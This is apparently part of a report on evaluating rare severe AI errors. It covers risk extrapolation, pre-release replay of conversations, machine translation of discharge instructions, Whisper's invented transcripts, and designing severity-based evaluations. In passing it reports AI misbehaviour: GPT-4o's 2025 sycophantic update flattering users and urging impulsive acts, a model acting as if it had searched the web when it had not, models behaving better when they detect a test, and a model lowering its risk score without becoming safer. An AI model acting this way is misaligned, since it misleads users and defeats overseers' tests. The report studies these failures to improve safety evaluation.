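Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries would probably fail about once in every 60 attempts.

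Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and it was too low in 34%. Typical queries were a poor guide to the worst ones. When the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead, the forecast was too low in 72% of cases.

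A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts outside it were off by far more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The direction of the error also matters for safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms and wasted checks. It proposes a scoring rule designed for rare probabilities, since a simple average of the errors would treat all estimates near zero as almost equally good.

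*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) names two conditions for an accurate forecast. The highest scores must continue along the same line, and the test must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. The second condition is more troubling because the test provides no evidence of whether it holds. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous in a way that the others are not, a test of a million prompts will almost certainly include none of the dangerous ones. The line would then describe only the other prompts, although ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred dangerous ones.

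This problem also occurred in a test on real user prompts marked as toxic. The researchers forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues got much better results, but they drew their test and deployment queries from the same artificial source, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

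Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a simple agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. The training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and the agent's worst loss by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training to perform well reduced the forecast error by a factor of 15, and the special training had a clear advantage only when the researchers also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts. They also acknowledge that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

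Extrapolation can be safer than importance sampling for testing agents, which are programs that act on their own by running code, sending messages or moving money. Importance sampling requires the evaluator to cause many failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum note can be dangerous if the failures are severe.

### Replaying real use

Every estimate so far applies to the test inputs, which may not resemble those the model receives in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, reduced this problem by using real conversations. The researchers removed identifying details from conversations with an older model, deleted the model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Another program then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. After each release, the researchers could compare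 these counts with the model's behaviour in actual use.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better than that assumption for rates that changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 and the true figure was 35.2, so it was 21 times too low. The main cause was a difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers calculate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

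Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, 2,000 outputs without a failure are weak evidence that it rarely fails in real use.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the world. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other programs in one task, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the other programs' responses, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier responses, the imitation was good enough that a program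 comparing a real run with a simulated one picked the real one only about half the time.

Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a severe mistake. If an agent makes such a mistake in one step out of 100,000 and a task takes 300 steps, about 0.3% of tasks will contain at least one. To give its users the same protection, a company that tests single steps would need a far lower failure rate than one that tests whole tasks.

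Even a faithful replay of past conversations can miss rare failures if it is too small. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. They add that this would not help with failures that only a new ability makes possible, because old conversations may never call for that ability.

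## The same problem in medicine, speech recognition and chat assistants

Patients leaving a hospital usually receive written instructions about their medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs. A doctor can write these in English and have a program translate them within seconds, but often cannot read the translation. Medical researchers have repeatedly tested such translations and, unlike WMT's raters, they rate errors by what could happen to the patient.

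*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate on 100 emergency department instructions containing 647 sentences. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English, and clinicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and whether any error could harm the patient. They rated 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones as accurate. Errors that could cause significant harm occurred in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%).

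One original sentence told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking with the kidney doctor. In medical English, "hold" means to stop taking a medicine temporarily. The Spanish translation told the patient to keep the medicine, and the Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

The share of accurate sentences gives a greeting the same weight as a sentence about a dose. None of the 23 greetings contained a harmful error in either language, but 13 of the 82 Chinese sentences about medication did (16%). When the doctor's sentence had a spelling or grammar mistake, 25% of the Chinese translations contained a harmful error. An English reader would understand that "low back stain" means a strain, but the translations described a spot on the patient's back.

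Patients receive whole instructions, so a 2% rate of harmful sentences can affect more than 2% of patients. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, about 14% of the Spanish instructions and 41% of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. The true shares may be lower because errors often cluster. The researchers also deliberately included many instructions with medication changes, which probably raised the error rates.

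### Good averages for some languages only

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft translation program on 34 discharge instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle, divided into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators rated machine and human translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which, and asked paediatricians about errors whose medical effect was unclear. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it. One such error changed "changes in sensation" after surgery to "changes in poetry".

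The table shows the mean rating for adequacy, which covers accuracy and completeness, and the share of sections with a clinically impactful error:

| Language | Adequacy, machine | Adequacy, professional | Impactful errors, machine | Impactful errors, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.61 | 4.70 | 7% | 7% |
| Chinese | 4.23 | 4.72 | 52% | 20% |
| Vietnamese | 3.82 | 4.36 | 41% | 14% |
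| Somali | 2.59 | 4.45 | 92% | 13% |

The machine's Chinese translations had a higher mean adequacy than its Vietnamese ones, but more of them contained an impactful error. The same was true of the human translations. The raters also scored the severity of errors, and the machine's four languages ranked in the same order by mean severity score as by error rate. An average can therefore reflect harm reasonably well if each rating measures harm.

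The 52% for Chinese is not comparable with the 8% that Khoong and colleagues found, because it applies to whole sections and includes errors that would only delay care. The raters also seem to have been strict, since the professional translators' own rates ranged from 7% to 20%.

If a hospital averaged these results over all its patients, it could easily overlook the Somali families. If 95% of its translations were into Spanish and 5% into Somali, the mean severity score, where 5 means no effect on care, would be about 4.55 for the machine and 4.68 for professionals. That gap is smaller than the 0.2 points Martos and colleagues had set as the smallest difference that matters clinically, so the machine would seem good enough. Yet 92% of the sections that Somali families received would contain an impactful error. The researchers avoided this mistake by analysing each language separately.

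Other studies found similar gaps. In Taira, Kreger and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), native speakers rated translations of 20 common phrases. Accuracy was 94% for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) describes a test of 20 standard instructions for parents, in which the rate of clinically significant errors for Haitian Creole was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professional translators.

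### Language models on the same task

Newer programs seem to do better, at least in widely used languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) gives an accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of whole instructions contained a potentially harmful error, far below the 14% and 41% estimated from the 2019 data, although the two samples may differ in difficulty.

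The sample was probably small. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, an earlier poster on this comparison presented by Khoong, describes 50 instructions. If the final study used the same number, 6% would be three instructions, and the true rate could be nearly 15%.

The most favourable evidence comes from a conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026). GPT-4o, Google Translate and human translators each translated 53 instructions into Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and professional interpreters rated the 477 translations. Both programs were "non-inferior" to people in adequacy, meaning and severity, and the rate of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly. The raters often mistook machine translations for human ones. Hospitals are right to compare the programs with people, because human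 translators make severe errors too.

But neither finding rules out a difference that would matter to patients. "Non-inferior" meant that the mean was less than 0.5 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. If one translation in nine dropped from the best severity score to the worst, the mean would fall by only 0.44 points. The comparison of error rates is more relevant, but it has little power to detect differences in how often rare errors occur. With 53 instructions in a language, even a difference between two harmful translations by people and seven by a program could be due to chance.

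In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), professional medical translators rated translations of four instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The mean scores were 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Microsoft Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate, and did not differ significantly overall. Yet the translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate and none in ChatGPT-4's. The averages may have hidden a difference in safety, but ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, so by the rule of three its rate of harmful translations could still be as high as about one in four.

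Having a person correct the machine's output can close much of the gap between languages. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on translating 20 instructions into six languages, and linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations. GPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations and 3.9 for GPT-4o's output after a linguist corrected it. Across all six languages, correcting a text took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating it from scratch. The quality scores are averages, so they don't show how many harmful errors the linguists removed or missed.

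All these models are older than today's best, which probably make fewer harmful errors. Samples of 4 to 53 instructions are too small to show how rare those errors have become. The studies also rated potential harm and did not follow patients to see whether anyone was hurt.

### Helping physicians notice harmful translations

A doctor who cannot read Chinese could check a machine translation by using quality estimation or by having the program translate it back into English. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in a study of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 30 repeated the task with a quality label based on a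 version of COMET, and 35 with a back-translation by Google.

Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. According to COMET's labels, two of these nine were consistent with the source, five retained most of its meaning, and only two belonged in the lowest category, for translations with significant parts missing.

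The study's main measure was a score that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones, averaged over all 28 sentences. As a percentage, it can range from −100 to 100. The physicians' mean rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations.

On the dangerous sentences the result was the opposite. The table shows the share of physicians who correctly withheld a faulty translation:

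| Subject of the sentence | Risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and three medicines for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Mehandru and colleagues list results for six of the nine riskier sentences. On average, 87% of the physicians with back-translations withheld the translations of these sentences, compared with 46% of those with quality labels. A hospital that chose the method with the better overall score would choose quality labels, even though physicians using them let through a larger number of dangerous translations.

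Quality labels scored better overall because they helped physicians recognise good translations, which made up more than half of the sample. Back-translation can introduce its own errors and make a good translation look bad, and the patient may then leave without written instructions. It can also hide an error, which may be why few physicians in either group rejected the sentence about ibuprofen. The experiment used only 28 sentences, which the researchers chose partly for their difficulty, so its percentages don't apply to ordinary instructions.

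### AI-written clinical notes

Hospitals also use language models to turn a recorded consultation into a note for the patient's file. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to classify the errors in such notes and assess the harm they could do. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 1.47%, or about 191 sentences, and an omission rate of 3.45%.

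Omissions were more common than hallucinations. But according to a summary by the software vendor Respan, the study classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A fifth of the hallucinations were in the note's treatment plan, where a false statement could lead to a wrong prescription or test.

Major hallucinations therefore occurred in about 0.65% of sentences, or one in 155. If they were spread evenly, about 12% of notes with 20 sentences would contain one. The rate combines all 18 set-ups, so it doesn't describe any particular product. Asgari and colleagues also report that better instructions and workflows reduced major errors below published rates for human note-taking. Their preprint shows that most of them worked at Tortus AI, which sells software of this kind, so an independent replication would be valuable.

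That study counted errors, but many others rate notes on a scale and report the mean. In 2024, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared notes for the doctors who take over a patient from the emergency department. Clinicians gave AI-written notes a mean of 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and physician-written ones 4.16. The study also published how often each score occurred. A score of 2, the lowest that any note received for completeness, made up 8% of ratings for the AI's notes and 2% for the physicians'. A small gap between the means thus accompanied a fourfold difference in poor ratings. (The published counts imply slightly different means, 3.89 and 4.21.)

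*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, presumably because the studies used different definitions and tasks as well as different models.

### Speech recognition and invented sentences

Researchers usually evaluate speech recognition by the word error rate:

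word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Like BLEU, word error rate gives every word the same weight, so leaving out "not" counts as much as leaving out "um". It also makes invented sentences hard to see. Suppose a program transcribes 1,000 recordings of 20 words each and gets 5% of the words wrong. In ten of the recordings, it also adds a made-up ten-word sentence. These 100 extra words raise the error rate from 5% to 5.5%. If its developers then reduce the ordinary errors to 4.4%, the total falls to 4.9%, and the program scores better than one with 5% ordinary errors and no invented sentences.

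OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, sometimes invents sentences. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested it on recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that, among more than 13,000 clips, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. It also reports that the researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or implied a false authority. That is roughly 50 transcripts, or 0.4% of the total.

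In one of Koenecke's examples, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added several sentences in which someone kills a number of people. A reader who knew the context would probably recognise this as nonsense, but a shorter invention in a police interview or a medical record could be much harder to spot. The researchers judged harm from the text, so the 38% does not measure how often such transcripts hurt anyone.

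The invented text disproportionately affected people whose recordings contained long stretches without speech, which are common in aphasia. According to the AI Incident Database, other widely used speech recognition tools did not have this problem. An error rate averaged over the general public would barely reflect it, because few speakers have aphasia. People with aphasia may also find it harder to correct a false transcript.

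More recent studies have tested Whisper on recordings without any speech. Word error rate can't be calculated for these, because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Hallucinations are easy to count, however, because any text the model produces is one. The rate seems to depend heavily on which sounds are used. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on another set, reduced to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity.

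Other speech models have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise, while a model trained to recognise its own uncertainty did so for 4.5%. Whisper's errors may also spread to other models that developers have trained on its transcripts.

These rates are much higher than the 1% on AphasiaBank, but they apply only to recordings without speech, so they don't show that the problem has grown. The invented text is also often just a repeated acknowledgement or a phrase from film subtitles. If 1% of a hospital's recordings contained no speech and Whisper produced text for 40% of them, 0.4% of all its transcripts would be entirely invented. Like unit errors in translated news, this failure is rare overall because the situation that triggers it is rare, even though it is common in that situation.

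### A chatbot that agreed too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes what went wrong (OpenAI, 2025).

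Before the release, the model had done well on automatic tests of abilities such as maths, coding and general usefulness. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

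This fault was widespread rather than rare. The update had changed the model's general behaviour, so even a small sample of conversations would have contained examples. The tests missed the fault because they did not measure it, and it may even have improved the results of the user trial. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but still supported the release.

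Checking the lowest ratings probably would not have helped much either, because users who enjoy being agreed with give high ratings. In the earlier formula, the loss *d* was zero or negative for many of the faulty answers, as it was for the translation with "six metres".

The worst consequences may still have been rare. Most people who were overpraised for an essay presumably came to no harm, but someone in a mental health crisis might have acted on the model's encouragement. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health but gives no average scores, exact number of trial users or count of harmful answers, so readers can't tell from its account how often such harm occurred. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

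### Right once or right every time

A model with a high average score can also answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four closely related questions.

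The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, they scored 100%, so there were no questions that these models always failed.

Much of the drop follows from requiring several correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right in 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of cases. The single-try average was therefore accurate, but it didn't measure how often the model is right every time over repeated tries, which matters to someone who uses it for the same task every day.

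An average score of 97% can mean that a model always fails on 3% of questions, or that it fails on every question 3% of the time. Developers can find the first kind of failure by asking each question once, and users can learn to avoid those questions. The second kind is harder to find and avoid.

Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The percentages also don't measure harm, because the researchers scored answers as right or wrong and chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd, not necessarily dangerous. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs might misread a chart in a medical file, but this test doesn't show how often it would.

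### Which cases show rare severe errors

The clearest case outside translation is Whisper, which invented harmful text in about 0.4% of transcripts. A few added words hardly change an overall word error rate. Major hallucinations in clinical notes were nearly as rare, although that study measured error rates directly instead of starting from a good average. Google's 2019 Spanish translations of discharge instructions also fit the pattern, with 92% of sentences accurate and 2% potentially harmful.

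The Somali translations show a different problem. Their errors were common and their average score was low, so only an average over all languages would have hidden the errors. The Chinese translations in the same study had a good mean score for adequacy, although half of the sections contained an impactful error. These errors were not rare, but the mean hid them because the raters were scoring adequacy, which is only loosely related to harm.

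The sycophantic chatbot had a common fault that its developers had not tested for, and more of the same tests would not have revealed it. *Humanity's First Exam* is about inconsistency, and the errors models make on it are infrequent on a single try but mostly harmless. Repeating it with questions on which a wrong answer could injure someone would provide evidence about severe errors.

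## Designing an evaluation that shows severe errors

An imaginary company has developed two versions of a program that translates medicine leaflets from English into Spanish. One version, Fluent, writes natural Spanish. The other, Literal, stays closer to the English and often sounds stiff, so its average scores are worse. Before releasing either, the company wants to know how often each version makes an error that could injure a patient.

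### Writing down which errors are severe

The company decides what counts as severe before anyone reads a translation, because people who already prefer one version may excuse its errors. It imagines a patient at home who cannot read English and will follow the Spanish leaflet without asking anyone. An error is severe if it could lead this patient to take the wrong amount, take the medicine when it is dangerous, or fail to get help in time.

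| Severe error | Leaflet | Translation, turned back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or timing | "One tablet every 12 hours" | "One tablet every 2 hours" |
| Reversed warning | "Do not drink alcohol" | "Drink alcohol" |
| Missing warning | "Call a doctor if your face swells" | (nothing) |
| Wrong use | "For use on the skin only" | "For use in the mouth only" |

A wrong manufacturer's address or a clumsy sentence doesn't count as a severe error. The categories that Specia wrote for WMT's annotators are a useful checklist, but toxic language will hardly ever appear in a leaflet, and missing warnings need a separate category.

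Definitions from other projects can also fail in less obvious ways. Minder and colleagues call an error critical if someone would have to rewrite the content completely. That makes sense for scientific abstracts, but it would exclude a translation error like "every 2 hours", which a translator can fix by typing one digit.

Annotators often disagree about severity. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) write that on a single segment "two linguists are bound to have three opinions". They see this as a property of language, not a failing of the linguists.

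The company only needs a definition of a severe error that fits this leaflet and this patient. Two pharmacists grade each error independently, and the company calculates the rate of severe errors once with the disputed cases and once without them. If both rates lead to the same decision, the company doesn't need to resolve the pharmacists' disagreements.

### Choosing which translations to read

Lommel and colleagues advise using more than 200 sentences to get a stable quality rating. That is far too few for rare errors.

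They also point out that errors are not spread evenly through texts. The company therefore takes 20 random sentences from each of 2,000 leaflets instead of reading a few leaflets in full. Both versions translate these 40,000 sentences, and an automatic detector flags 2,000 of each version's translations as possibly wrong. The other 38,000 include 8,000 that contain a number, a negation or a warning, and 30,000 that do not.

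Translators with medical experience then read all 2,000 flagged translations and a random 2,000 from each of the other two groups. They don't know which version produced a translation or whether the detector flagged it, since they might otherwise read flagged sentences more carefully. The pharmacists grade the errors the translators find.

| Group | Translations | Read | Each error counts as | Severe errors found, Fluent | Severe errors found, Literal |
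|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 24 | 6 |
| Not flagged, with a number, negation or warning | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Not flagged, all others | 30,000 | 2,000 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The readers saw only a quarter of the second group, so each error they found there stands for four. The estimated rates are

Fluent: (24 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 15) / 40,000 = 0.09%

Literal: (6 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 15) / 40,000 = 0.025%

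Without these weights, Fluent's rate would appear to be 27 in 6,000, or 0.45%, which is five times too high. But a purely random sample of 6,000 translations would have contained only five or six of Fluent's severe errors and one or two of Literal's.

Reading 6,000 translations takes 250 hours at two and a half minutes each. This is expensive, but reading all 40,000 would take about 1,700 hours. The company shouldn't save money by hiring faster raters, because hurried raters miss most of the severe errors.

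To find out how many errors its readers miss, the company secretly plants 100 errors, such as a changed digit or a dropped "not", in correct translations. If the readers find 80, the true error rates are probably about a quarter higher than the estimates. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so this correction could be too small.

### Reporting the rate with its upper limit

The readers found no severe errors in the last group, but they read only 2,000 of its 30,000 translations. The company therefore calculates an upper limit for each group and adds the three together. To be 95% confident that all three limits hold at once, it uses a stricter level of 98.3% for each. At that level, finding no errors is compatible with an expected count of up to 4.1, finding one with up to 6.1, and finding six with up to 13.7. For Literal, this gives

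(13.7 × 1 + 6.1 × 4 + 4.1 × 15) / 40,000 = 0.25%

More than half of this limit comes from the group in which nobody found a severe error, so reading more of the apparently harmless sentences would lower the limit most. This reading is tedious, however, and a manager would want to cut it first.

The company's report lists severe errors beside the average score. Its first row is an MQM score for ordinary errors only, with 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

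| | Fluent | Literal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty for ordinary errors, per sentence | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Severe errors, estimate | 0.09% | 0.025% |
| Severe errors, upper limit | 0.34% | 0.25% |
| Leaflets with a severe error, estimate | 9% | 2.5% |

The last row assumes leaflets of 100 sentences with errors scattered at random. It is the most useful row for a pharmacist, who hands out whole leaflets.

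### Four ways to combine quality and severity

Choosing a version requires a rule for combining the two kinds of result. In 1,000 sentences, Fluent makes 300 minor and 40 major errors, and Literal makes 500 minor and 60 major. For simplicity, we assume no sentence contains more than one error.

| Rule | Fluent | Literal | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty, 25 points for a severe error | 0.52 | 0.81 | Fluent |
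| Mean penalty, 1,000 points for a severe error | 1.40 | 1.05 | Literal |
| Upper limit of at most 0.1% severe errors | 0.34% | 0.25% | Neither passes |
| Two separate numbers | 0.50 and 0.09% | 0.80 and 0.025% | Depends on the reader |
| Mean penalty of the worst 5% of sentences | 4.6 | 5.1 | Fluent |
| Mean penalty of the worst 0.1% of sentences | 23 | 10 | Literal |

Raising the weight of a severe error makes Literal win only if the weight exceeds about 460 points, so the company would have to defend the claim that one dangerous instruction is as bad as 460 clumsy phrases. Some translation software doesn't allow a weight that high. According to Smartling's help page *What is MQM*, the weights of all severity levels together cannot exceed 100. If a minor error is worth 1 point and a major one 5, a critical error can be worth at most 94, so Fluent wins.

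Under a limit on severe errors, unlike a weighted score, good style cannot make up for too many of them. If the limit is 0.1%, the company can release neither version yet. The limit is as arbitrary as a weight, but it is easier to discuss. A pharmacist can say how many faulty leaflets would be unacceptable, but would struggle to say how many clumsy phrases are as bad as one reversed warning.

Each version is better on one of the two numbers, so reporting them separately doesn't produce an overall winner, but it does help buyers choose. A pharmacy would probably choose Literal, while a company that wants rough translations for its own pharmacists to correct might prefer Fluent.

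Which version does worse on its worst sentences depends on how many of them the measure includes. Literal does worse on the worst 5%, which are mostly major errors, because it makes more of those. Fluent does worse on the worst 0.1%, which are largely severe errors for Fluent but only a quarter severe for Literal. Both rows use a penalty of 25 points for a severe error. A developer who has seen the results could pick whichever share favours the version they prefer.

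For medicine leaflets, the best approach is to apply the limit on severe errors first and use the average score only to choose between versions that pass. The company should still publish both the severe error rate and the average score, so that a hospital with a stricter limit can apply its own.

### Industry rules on critical errors

Parts of the translation industry already treat critical errors separately. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a guide from the software company Localazy, lists the penalty for a critical error as "25 or automatic fail". *Business Critical Errors* (2022), a presentation at a machine translation conference, describes errors that make a translation "unfit" for a customer even if its language seems good.

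ISO 5060, the international standard for evaluating translations (*Translation services*, 2024), has separate clauses on severity levels and critical errors. In *ISO 5060:2024*, an introduction for translation companies, Balbo explains that companies and their clients can define which errors are critical. She gives a single wrong number in a medical text as a possible example. The standard offers only guidance, and nobody can be certified for following it.

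A pass mark based on penalty points is weaker than an automatic fail if the formula divides the penalty by the text's length. Under TQAuditor's *Quality score formula*, a critical error can lower the score by 20 points in a 1,000-word text but by only 10 in a 2,000-word text. With a pass mark of 85 out of 100, a doubled dose would be enough to fail a 1,000-word medicine leaflet but not a 2,000-word one.

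Failing a text for one critical error is sensible when someone has read the whole text and can correct it. It is a poor rule for approving a translation program, because a smaller test is less likely to find an error. If the company released any version with no severe errors in 200 sentences, Fluent would pass 84% of the time and Literal 95%, even though Fluent makes severe errors more than three times as often.

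Factories face the same problem when they accept or reject a large batch after inspecting a few items. Lommel and colleagues recommend borrowing factories' methods for very small samples. These methods estimate the consumer's risk, which is the chance that a bad batch passes, and the producer's risk, which is the chance that a good one fails. Under the 200-sentence rule, patients would bear nearly all the risk. A rule based on the upper limit protects them better because a version the company has barely tested cannot pass.

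### ParseBench-2

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first decide how heavily to penalize each error, then build metrics that apply those penalties. They work at LlamaIndex, a company that sells document parsers, which are programs that turn scanned or formatted pages into text and tables for other software. A parser can copy nearly everything on a page correctly and still change the one number a reader needs.

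The researchers first listed 240 kinds of error and 90 harmless variations and set the required drop in a page's score, from 0 to 100:

| Severity | Example | Required drop |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: can mislead a reader | "not" added or dropped | at least 10 points |
| Major: leaves a visible gap | a value missing beside its label | at least 5 points |
| Minor: keeps the meaning | a spelling mistake | 1 to 25 points |
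| Harmless | the same table in a different format | none |

They left 24 of the 240 kinds of error ungraded because their severity depends on the use. The program also stores detected errors separately from the penalties, so users who disagree with a grade can recalculate the scores without running the parsers again. The leaflet company could handle its disputed errors in the same way.

The researchers check each metric with minimal pairs, as in DEMETR, but also specify how far the score must fall. For example, changing $4,200 on a form to $4,700 must lower the score by at least 10 points. AI coding agents then revise the metric to bring it closer to the required drops, and people review each revision. The agents may not change the required drops. In one case, a metric treated a change from 35 to 3.5 as a rewording. After the repair, the share of test tables on which this error lowered the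 score by the required amount rose from 56% to 98%.

A page's final score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the content the parser recovered. The other is a cap that depends only on the errors:

cap = 100 − 10 × critical errors − 5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

Minor errors together can lower the cap by at most 15 points. The first error at each level usually lowers the cap by the full amount however long the page is, which avoids the problem with TQAuditor's formula. Further errors lower it less on long pages. Five wrong numbers lower the cap to 50 on a page of 300 words and symbols, and to 76.7 on a page of 1,200.

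The new metrics penalize severe errors much more reliably than older ones. The formatting metric, which checks for errors such as a deleted clause that still appears valid, lowered the score enough in 96% of cases with a critical error, compared with 5% for its predecessor. An older metric for tables still gave a score of 98.7 when ten numbers in a 459-cell table were wrong.

The difference also appeared in the output of real parsers. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a table of percentages, while LlamaIndex's own parser copied the page correctly. An older metric gave both outputs 98.6, but ParseBench-2 gave Mistral's 58.7 and LlamaIndex's 100.

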